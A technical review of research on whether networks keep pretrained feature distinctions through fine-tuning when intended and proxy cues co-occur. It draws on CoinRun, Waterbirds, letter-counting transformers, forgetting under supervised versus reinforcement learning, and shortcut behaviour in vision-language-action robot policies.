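When the cues always co-occur and the labels are correct, both noise levels are zero, so the formula for *α* gives 0/0 and doesn't favour either cue. Which cue is favoured then depends on other influences, such as how far each cue moves the pretrained activations. Real reward signals usually contain some noise, though. If an agent always got its reward for reaching the wall but sometimes failed to get it for touching the coin, fine-tuning would tend to shift its features towards the wall.

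These findings conflict less once we distinguish networks that already had features for a cue from networks that had to learn them. The Waterbirds network already had features for birds from ImageNet pretraining, so it only had to retain them during fine-tuning on matching pairs. A network that starts from random weights has to learn features for trucks, and an easy, perfectly correlated digit removes most of the training pressure to do so. Even 1% of mismatched images restores some of that pressure. A simple cue such as colour requires little learning, since probes can often decode it from an untrained network.

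A pretrained network may not keep a cue through fine-tuning, even with clean labels. Izmailov and colleagues tried to decode the misleading cue before and after fine-tuning. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of their pretrained models as the models learned to recognise blond hair. Backgrounds in Waterbirds showed no consistent trend.

### Features that respond to both cues

Last-layer retraining can only reweight features as a whole, so it works less well when a single feature responds to both cues. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into images of malignant lesions to create the missing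 combination for retraining and testing.

| Accuracy (%) | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Retraining greatly improved the detection of malignant lesions without a patch, but it produced many more false alarms for benign ones. The lowest score in the table rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%. In the last row, pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion barely changed the original network's accuracy but raised the retrained network's by 13 points. Perhaps the new last layer had learned to recognise pasted patches, which appear only in malignant images. If so, the patch was still influencing the diagnosis, and the artificial conflict examples had introduced a new misleading cue.

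Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining kept some of these mixed neurons, and no single weight could have separated their two responses.

In convolutional networks such as ResNet, which compute each feature at many locations in the image, much of the mixing happens when the network averages each feature over those locations before the last layer. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied networks trained on Dominoes with vehicles and other photographed objects as the intended cue. At a single location, a feature usually responded almost entirely to one half of the image or the other, but after averaging it responded to both.

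To measure the effect, they swapped one half of an image for the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. In the original network, swapping the intended half accounted for 69.9% of the combined effect of the two swaps. A new last layer raised this share to 81.6%. When they also replaced the plain average over locations with a learned weighting, the share reached 95.2%, close to the 95.6% for a network trained on images with uninformative digits. So the network had kept the cues separate up to the averaging step, and the usual form of last-layer retraining underestimates what earlier layers retain.

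The new weighting gave no advantage on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A coin and a wall are in different places on the screen, so they should be among the easier cases. Texture and shape overlap completely in ordinary photographs, and Kirichenko and colleagues had limited success in shifting a network from texture to shape. When the two conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

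### Did pretraining supply the feature?

A probe that finds bird features in a fine-tuned network doesn't show when the network learned them. Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues partly answer this by fitting new last layers to networks with only pretraining, networks with only training on the task, and networks with both. The table includes one language task, MultiNLI, in which the model BERT classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the misleading cue, because they are common in contradictions.

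| Worst-group accuracy (%) with a new last layer | Pretraining only | Task training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 73.1 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences) | 37.4 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

A larger network, pretrained on an expanded version of ImageNet, scored 94% on Waterbirds before fine-tuning and 94.3% afterwards, so nearly all of its accuracy came from pretraining. Many of the species in Waterbirds are also classes in that version of ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor measure of how well a method learns features. Because pretraining already supplies the features, the dataset is a good test of whether fine-tuning preserves them.

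The low score without pretraining is partly due to the small dataset. Chew and Wang reached 73.3% on mismatched images with a smaller network trained from scratch, although they averaged over both kinds of mismatch instead of taking the worse one. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, the network learned most of what it needed about hair from the task itself.

Results on MultiNLI show that the feature need not come wholly from either pretraining or task training. Either stage alone gave a score not far above chance for three possible answers (37.4% and 45.4%), while the two together gave 73.8%. Pretraining apparently supplied the components of the feature, and task training combined them. Without pretraining, BERT encoded the relation between the sentences poorly, but a probe could detect the misleading negation words with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% in the pretrained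 model.

Izmailov and colleagues also used two datasets that look much less like ImageNet, one of chest X-rays and one of satellite images from different parts of the world, in which the network had to recognise types of land use. On both, for every pretrained model they tried, a new last layer worked better on the network after it was fine-tuned on the task than before. Pretraining still mattered, because networks that started from random weights were not competitive on the satellite images. Across all the image datasets, pretraining on labelled photographs gave the best results.

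In all these comparisons, the training data included at least some examples that separated the cues. The closest comparison for perfect co-occurrence is between the untouched pretrained network, which scored 88.7% on Waterbirds, and the network fine-tuned only on matching pairs, which scored 89.9%. The scores are so close that the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning preserved the pretrained features. But the researchers fitted each network's last layer on a different balanced sample, and the scores could also be similar if fine-tuning lost some old features and learned some new ones.

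A cleaner experiment would fit each network's last layer on the same balanced images and add a copy of the pretrained network fine-tuned on backgrounds with no birds in them. If that copy recognised birds as well as the network fine-tuned on matching pairs, the bird features would have to come from pretraining, with nothing added by the pairs. If it did worse, the matching pairs must have strengthened or protected those features, even though the background alone was enough to predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network on backgrounds alone, but they report only how well it recognised backgrounds.

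## Do language models keep pretrained distinctions through fine-tuning?

When a model does worse at something after fine-tuning, researchers usually call this forgetting. Forgetting a distinction between two cues can mean three things. The distinction may be gone from the activations, it may still be there but have no effect on the output, or fine-tuning may have added a new feature that responds to both cues so strongly that it obscures the difference between them.

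The last case is the least obvious. Suppose a model's activations are (1, 0, 0) for a coin alone and (0, 1, 0) for a wall alone, and fine-tuning makes the third number 5 whenever either appears. The activations become (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). The angle between them shrinks from 90° to 16°, and an output that depends only on the third number is the same for both. But their difference is still (1, −1, 0), so a probe can tell them apart. Removing the new feature would also restore the 90° angle, which would be impossible if fine-tuning had erased the distinction.

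### Counting letters

The image experiments left some doubt about which features came from pretraining. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by designing the pretraining themselves. They trained small transformers, with about 3 million weights, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that set a task, such as counting how often "a" occurs in the last 40 letters. They then fine-tuned the models on a single task, counting "b".

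In the misleading version of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more "b" than "a", so a model could also get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. The researchers varied how many of the fine-tuning strings followed this pattern. They also varied the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about "b", from 0.1% to 30%. The table shows how accurately the models counted "b" in strings that break the pattern, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

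| Share of pretraining questions about "b" | Before fine-tuning (%) | Pattern in 80% of strings (%) | Pattern in all strings (%) | Pattern in all strings, learning rate ten times lower (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1 | 85.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 99.4 | 3.6 | 30.5 |
| 30% | 99.9 | 100 | 19.6 | 73.9 |

When 80% of the strings followed the pattern, the models learned to count "b" or continued to do so. When all of them followed it, the model with the least practice got every conflict string wrong, as it would if it always counted "a" and added one. More practice in pretraining helped, but a model that had counted "b" almost perfectly before fine-tuning got only 20% right afterwards. Its accuracy fell gradually and was still 90% after 1,000 steps. The drop was smaller on a second task, finding the sixth "b" in a string, where the model with the most practice ended at 52%, or 95%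 with the lower learning rate.

This experiment closely resembles the CoinRun problem. Pretraining had taught the models to count each letter separately, but the fine-tuning data never separated the two counts. Having learned the distinction didn't reliably preserve the intended behaviour. The result is also surprising in theory. In the linear account of feature distortion, features hardly change when there is little error, and a model that already counts "b" correctly has little error.

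### A wrapper around an intact capability

Jain and colleagues then examined the internals of the models that had little practice with "b". They concluded that fine-tuning had left the ability to count "a" mostly intact and added a thin "wrapper" that in this case only has to add one.

They trained linear probes on the output of every layer and found that most fine-tuned models still computed the count of "a", at about the same depth as the pretrained model. The probes became less accurate only when the model had little training on "b" and fine-tuning used the higher of the two learning rates. The researchers then used gradients to estimate which neurons most hindered the old task, and deleted them. In models fine-tuned with the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced accuracy on "b". This method uses the answers to the old task to choose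 neurons, so it is a mild form of retraining, but such a small change could hardly rebuild a lost ability to count.

A third test was to fine-tune the models again, this time to count "a". Models with plenty of practice at "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had learned to count only the other letter in pretraining took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the evidence from relearning is weaker for the models where the wrapper matters most.

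The researchers found the clearest wrapper in a transformer whose weights they set with a compiler, so that it counted "a" by a known method. After they fine-tuned it on strings that all followed the pattern, deleting a single weight raised its accuracy at counting "a" by more than 60 percentage points. Perfect co-occurrence also mattered in this model. At the highest learning rate, it counted "b" perfectly in conflict strings when 90% of the training strings followed the pattern, but scored only 0.7% when all of them did.

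However, the wrapper uses the count of "a", so fine-tuning favors keeping that count. In CoinRun terms, this is evidence that the proxy cue survives, but it doesn't show whether the intended cue survives in a model that has stopped following it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to answering it, because the model had stopped using the ability in question. They gave the counting task three names. In pretraining, one name applied to every letter and the other two only to "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" under the shared name. Afterward it failed to count "a" under that name, but it counted "a" perfectly under either of the other names, provided it had enough practice with "b" in pretraining. Even under the shared name, probes could find the count of "a" in the middle layers, so the model still had the ability but wasn't using it.

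Jain and colleagues also tested models with 91 million weights that had learned to write children's stories from instructions. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, and found that probes could still detect twists almost as well as before. Then they trained the models on twists again. The fairest comparison is between a model that had learned to disregard requests for a twist and one pretrained without twists. Both initially put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training, the first did so in 56% and the second in 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The loss on stories with twists is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the model pretrained without twists never reached.

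### Equal scores can hide different retention

A model's performance before fine-tuning poorly predicts how well a capability will survive it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* shows this in models that researchers pretrained on web text, trained further on a smaller dataset, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned on something else, such as chemistry. The smaller models had 135 million weights and learned from about 10 billion tokens in pretraining, while the larger ones had a billion weights and learned from 20 billion.

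Some of the models had already received part of the music data during pretraining. In a controlled test with the smaller models, the researchers continued the second stage until performance on music stopped improving, and all the models reached almost the same loss. The more music data a model had received in pretraining, the less its loss on music rose when it was then fine-tuned on chemistry.

This could be an effect of more music data, so the researchers also fixed the total amount. Moving some of it from the second stage into pretraining made the models worse at music before they learned chemistry but better at it afterwards. The researchers then tried many training settings and different datasets. In the smaller models, early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old capability and learning the new one in all four combinations. The larger models showed the same pattern,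 except that early exposure made no noticeable difference to the trade-off when the second stage taught them to follow instructions from a dataset called FLAN. It did help with a newer and more varied set of instructions.

The proposed explanation uses a two-layer linear network with three kinds of features. Invariant features have the same value in every task. Inconsistent features are active in every task but need different values in different tasks. Specialised features are active only in the second stage, here music. A linear network that starts with small weights learns strong features first, and later training can't create the ones it missed, as in the two-cue example. Without early exposure to music, the network has no specialised features for it and must adjust the inconsistent ones, which training on chemistry then changes again. With early exposure, the network stores part of the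 music information in specialised features. Chemistry texts never activate these features, so training on them leaves the features unchanged.

A small amount of early exposure can be enough. If the feature has strength *β* in the music data and music makes up a fraction *α* of pretraining, its effective strength is *αβ*, which only has to be large enough for the network to learn it. (The formal assumptions can't all hold as stated. They make a specialised feature less than half as strong as the change in the inconsistent features, but also stronger than those features in the mixed data. The basic mechanism doesn't seem to need both.)

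The explanation also applies to co-occurring cues, with one change. CoinRun activates the features for both coin and wall, so neither is specialised in this sense. In a linear network, fine-tuning instead leaves the difference between the two features unchanged. The letter-counting results suggest that this may not hold exactly in nonlinear networks.

The researchers also found some evidence for the same effect in a much larger model. They took a public version of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Before and after this fine-tuning, they measured its loss on 50,000 examples from the instruction training. Loss rose least on the most familiar examples, meaning those the original pretrained model had predicted best. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model had predicted equally well, loss rose about a quarter as much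 on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. All of these tests also measure performance on whole bodies of text, and that performance could stay good even if the model lost one particular distinction.

### What changes in the activations

Researchers can look for particular distinctions by finding features in the original model and checking whether they still work after fine-tuning. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words, with dictionaries trained on its instruction-tuned version. It replaces the instruction-tuned model's activations with the ones each dictionary rebuilds,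 then measures how much the model's loss increases. The two dictionaries did almost equally well at every layer tested except the deepest.

Most of the directions the instruction-tuned model uses must therefore have existed before instruction tuning. But instruction tuning is much broader than training on one task. Average loss is also a poor measure of rare features, because a dictionary could lose the distinction between coins and walls and still reconstruct ordinary text well.

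*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a tool that describes activations in words. A version trained on the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned copies, and performance dropped noticeably only for the largest model. The tool did worse mainly where fine-tuning had shifted the activations most, so measuring that shift is a quick way to check whether tools trained on the original model still work.

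Narrow fine-tuning can also add something new on top of existing features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged the differences between middle-layer activations before and after fine-tuning, over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts. An AI agent with access to these differences and five questions for each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

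To find out what this shift does, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original ones only along the direction of the shift. They tested three models that had learned false facts from invented documents. The replacement made predictions worse on the invented documents in all three models and better on ordinary web text in two. The third was inconclusive because replacing its activations along other directions also caused damage.

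This most resembles the kind of forgetting, among the three, in which a new feature covers old ones. Removing the shift improved performance on web text, so the model still had useful features. But the resemblance is incomplete, because a shift that is the same for every input can't reduce the difference between a coin and a wall. The researchers suggest that the shift arises because all the fine-tuning examples share a concept, and encoding that concept everywhere lowers the loss. If every rewarded screen contains both a coin and a wall, the same process could produce a feature for the pair, but nobody has shown this in a language model.

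Adding even one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially reduced the shift, although one of the models then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which is much more varied, caused little or no shift.

### Does the training method matter?

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and playing the arithmetic game Countdown. The supervised training used only correct answers from a larger model. The table gives, in percentage points, the improvement on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

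| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
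| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than supervised training in every case. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own current answers. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference in most of their tests. A simpler reinforcement learning method also caused little forgetting, though it improved less on most of the trained tasks. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers before each pass through the data. Using only answers the model had written before training began wasn't enough to get this reduction.

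Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage and connected it to how far training changes the model's outputs. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities for the possible answers *y*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [ *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ]

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are the same and grows as they move apart. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that is shown a handwritten digit and can correctly answer with any even digit if the digit is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose the digit is a 4 and the network starts with probabilities of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for odd digits. The closest distribution with only correct answers keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", giving 75% and 25%, and its divergence from the starting point is 0.22. If supervised training always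 gives "8" as the answer, the network has to move to 100% for "8", a divergence of 1.61.

They prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct policy with the smallest such divergence. In their small networks, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting very well (*R*² = 0.96), and in language models fairly well (0.71). The best predictor was the theorem's divergence with *p* and *q* swapped, but the unswapped version did almost as well in the small networks (0.93). Supervised training on the closest correct answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

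The theorem measures divergence on the inputs of the new task, where the coin and the wall always occur together and going for either produces the same actions. Both policies are therefore equally close to the original model, so preferring the closest policy doesn't determine which one is learned. Reinforcement learning might still damage the distinction less, but these benchmarks don't test that directly.

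Shenfeld and colleagues also found that changes in activations predicted forgetting much less well than changes in outputs did, with an *R*² of 0.52 to 0.55 in the small networks. So a large change in activations is a poor sign that a capability is gone, which fits the evidence for wrappers and added shifts.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests why supervised training can do harm even when every answer is correct. The answers have a particular style, and in a simple linear model, learning that style moves the boundary between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this when the gradients are exact and the start is symmetric, because it does not favor one correct answer over another.

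Restricting the updates may also protect old features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to them, which can change each layer in a limited number of directions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA learned less of the new task than full fine-tuning but also forgot less of what the model already knew. The early-exposure study used LoRA for the second stage of training and then full fine-tuning for the third. Models that had acquired a capability through LoRA generally had a worse trade-off between keeping it and learning the new task than models that had acquired it by training all their weights. Low-rank updates may therefore protect what a model already knows without making the capabilities they add durable.

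Replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning is more promising for co-occurring cues. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replay greatly reduces forgetting and allows a high learning rate without much loss. Penalising changes to the model's outputs on the replayed text worked better than training on that text again. Replay could also address the source of the problem if the replayed data include coins without walls and walls without coins. A small random sample of web data may contain very few such examples, so developers who know which cues are at risk would do better to select examples deliberately.

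## What do robot policies built on pretrained models do when the cues conflict?

A robot that has to fetch one of several objects faces much the same problem as the CoinRun agent, and the path of its arm shows which goal it pursues. Many robot policies (networks that turn observations into movements) also start from pretrained models. Researchers can therefore use them to test all four claims in the argument, including whether a distinction learned in pretraining guides behaviour.

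Researchers call these policies vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by training a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, on recordings of people operating robots. The model represents each patch of its camera images and each piece of its instruction as a token. In some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, the same network then outputs movements as if they were text. In others, such as π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate network called the action expert takes the model's activations as input and generates a short series of movements. Training on robot data often starts with pretraining on many robots and tasks, followed by narrow fine-tuning on a few tasks in one setting.

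### Why demonstrations tie the cues together

In most recordings, the scene gives away the task. If there is a drawer in view, the instruction was probably to open or close it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, work out how little a policy then gains from reading the instruction. Let *a* be the action, *v* the image and *ℓ* the instruction, and let *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If that uncertainty is at most a small number *ε*, the information the instruction adds about the action is

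*I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *v*) = *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) − *H*(*ℓ* | *v*, *a*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) ≤ *ε*

This quantity is also the gap between the lowest loss a policy can reach from images alone, *L*_VA, and the lowest it can reach with the instruction as well, *L*_VLA. So

*L*_VLA ≤ *L*_VA ≤ *L*_VLA + *ε*

Suppose there are two possible instructions and the image reveals the right one with 99% certainty. Then *ε* is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the image reveals nothing. A policy that ignores its instructions loses at most 0.08 bits per prediction, so training does little to make it use them. The bound doesn't determine which policy training finds, so Xu and colleagues also argue that a policy using only images is simpler and therefore easier to learn.

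A policy can also choose its movement from the instruction alone, without using the scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that demonstrations with the same instruction follow nearly the same path in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. A policy that looks up a path from the instruction therefore fits the data as well as one that finds the named object and reaches for it. The look of the scene, the words of the instruction and the current position of the named object all predict the same movement, but only the last two together give the intended goal.

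One part of LIBERO is a partial exception, because its ten tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the instructions with random sentences. π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 12% on these tasks, but only from 98% to 65% on another part of LIBERO where the layout identifies the task. Policies evidently learn to depend on language when the fine-tuning data require it.

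### Two tasks, each with its own viewpoint

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) deliberately made two cues co-occur. They fine-tuned several VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera viewpoint, so that viewpoint and instruction always matched. They then tested each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer the place that went with the viewpoint.

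The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest difference in viewpoint. It also covers task scrubbing, a remedy the researchers propose.

| Policy | Shortcuts, ordinary training (%) | Shortcuts, task scrubbing (%) | Success, ordinary training (%) | Success, task scrubbing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| SmolVLA, action expert not pretrained | 17 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
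| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 45 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, but their shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so the data alone don't determine which cue a policy follows. General ability doesn't predict it either. SmolVLA often followed the viewpoint when its backbone (the pretrained vision-language model) was Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores. Avoiding the shortcut was also not enough to do the task. Ordinary SmolVLA never went for the wrong place, but it completed only 10% of the crossed episodes.

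In a second test, the background colour matched the instruction during training. SmolVLA never followed the background in crossed episodes, but the variant with an older backbone and the variant whose action expert had no robot pretraining both followed it every time. SmolVLA's backbone is normally frozen during fine-tuning. If it stays frozen, fine-tuning can't have erased a distinction from it, so the failure must come from what the backbone already encoded or from how the action expert learned to use it. Only the second explanation is possible for the variant without action-expert pretraining, because it has the same backbone as SmolVLA. But robot pretraining doesn't always prevent the failure, since π0 had it too and followed the background every time.

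Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate a policy's preference without running the robot. They averaged the activations of the action tokens in the last layer for each of the two familiar combinations. Suppose a crossed input has the first task's instruction and the second task's viewpoint. Its activations *h* can lie closer to the average *c*_task, which shares its instruction, or to *c*_cue, which shares its viewpoint. The action margin is

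*m* = (‖*h* − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h* − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖

If *h* is 8 units from *c*_task and 4 from *c*_cue, and the two averages are 10 apart, the margin is 0.4. A positive margin means that the policy's internal plan is more like the one for the viewpoint than the one for the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate (Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two measures give the same ordering). The 21 combinations come from seven models at three settings each, so they are not all independent. Computing the margin also requires crossed inputs, but only the first frame of each.

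To find where the viewpoint affects the plan, the researchers blocked the action tokens from reading one source of information in one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, image information moved the plan towards the viewpoint. In later layers, the instruction could move it back. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA and weak or reversed in the models that took the shortcut.

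Task scrubbing is meant to make the task harder to identify from the images. During training, an extra classifier learns to predict the task from the visual tokens, while the visual part of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. Probes trained afterwards could still decode the task from the images, so scrubbing doesn't remove the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think it works because the visual signal keeps changing during training, which leaves the instruction as the more stable signal. Penalising attention to the images worked less well, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes.

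With π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. Average success on the familiar combinations also fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers used no crossed inputs in training, but they chose the strength of the scrubbing for each model by its success on those inputs. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to set the strength from the familiar combinations alone.

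### When the object moves or the request changes

Viewpoint is irrelevant to these tasks, so a policy can ignore it. Separating an object from its usual place is harder, because the policy has to find the object to reach it.

Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Four policies in simulation and two on real robots still went to the object named in the original instruction in 81% to 98% of trials. Yet linear probes on the instruction's tokens identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence of separate representations, because the tokens come from a sentence that names the object, and a model can carry the word "milk" through all its layers without connecting it to the carton in the picture.

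The researchers also split the instruction's activations into 12 shared components. These varied mainly with the requested object before fine-tuning and mainly with the scene afterwards. Information about the requested object remained but accounted for less of the variation, similar to what would happen if a pretrained feature remained alongside a new, stronger one.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy follows the scene or recalls a place from the instruction. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene alone and requested an object that was no longer where it had been in its own demonstrations. The table shows where the gripper first closed, over 100 or 200 episodes for each policy and test.

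| Policy | Object moved: its training place (%) | Object moved: the object (%) | New request: usual target of the scene (%) | New request: training place of the requested object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 84 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

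When the object was moved, five of the six policies almost always went to its old place. Their responses to a new instruction showed that they did so for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly repeated the movement they had learned for the scene. The three π policies responded to the new instruction, but they usually went to the place where they had learned to find the requested object.

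For π0.5, this seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that it went to the scene's original target in 86.5% of simulated trials. The layouts may explain part of the difference. In these LIBERO tasks, each target was in one of only two places during training, so a policy that goes to where it remembers the requested object will sometimes reach the original target. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the two groups may also have fine-tuned the model differently.

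Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in a wider range of tests. In 381 trials with altered tasks, π0.5 performed a familiar movement, or a mixture of familiar movements, 69% of the time and moved incoherently only 4% of the time. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. The arm adjusted to the shift each time, so π0.5 was still using its cameras, but it tracked the wrong object, the one that now stood where the requested object used to be.

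### Where the link between names and objects gets lost

A policy that reaches for the wrong place may no longer be able to locate the object, or it may locate the object but reach elsewhere. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues used attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer collects information from other tokens. They moved an object and measured the attention from the object's name to the image patches that now showed it, relative to the average patch.

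PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π policies start, passed this test. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, attention from its name moved with it. After robot pretraining but before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 behaved similarly, but in π0 and π0-FAST, attention to the moved object was below the image average. After fine-tuning, attention from the name to the moved object was still highest in π0.5. Over nine objects, it was 6.4 times the average in π0.5, 1.2 times in π0-FAST and 0.8 times in π0.

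Robot pretraining on a much larger collection of tasks had therefore already broken the link between words and places in π0 before the narrow fine-tuning. Attention measures this link only indirectly, but a second test gave a consistent result. When the researchers replaced the object's name with that of another object in view, the image tokens showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image in π0.5, but only about half as much in π0. Xu and colleagues note that π0.5's pretraining mixed robot recordings with web data. That could plausibly explain the difference, because the web data would have kept rewarding the link, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

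### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 can locate most moved objects but usually doesn't reach for them, so the next step is to find out whether the location information affects the arm at all. In π0.5, the instruction reaches the action tokens by two routes. In one, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the other, action tokens attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues cut each route by blocking the attention it depends on, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged.

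The test used 200 episodes with moved objects. The count of reaches excludes those to places where another task's target used to stand, since they might be shortcuts. By this count, the intact policy reached the moved object 29 times, and it completed the task 15 times. With the grounding pathway cut, it never reached the object. With the direct pathway cut, it reached the object 64 times and completed the task 81 times. Completions can outnumber reaches because they include the places excluded from the count of reaches. With both pathways cut, the policy reached the object only 4 times, so the reaches gained by cutting the direct pathway depended on grounding.

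The object's position influenced the arm, but the direct pathway from the instruction usually outweighed it. Training would not have revealed the conflict, because both pathways lead to the same place when the object is in its usual position. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway cut. In π0, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object, as expected if the link between name and place is already gone.

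Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a correction called pathway-separated guidance. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random numbers and repeatedly adding a small step in a predicted direction, *v*. The researchers recalculate *v* with each pathway cut. The change from cutting a pathway gives its contribution, *v*_g for grounding and *v*_d for the direct route, and the corrected direction is

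*ṽ* = *v* + *a*·*v*_g − *b*·*v*_d

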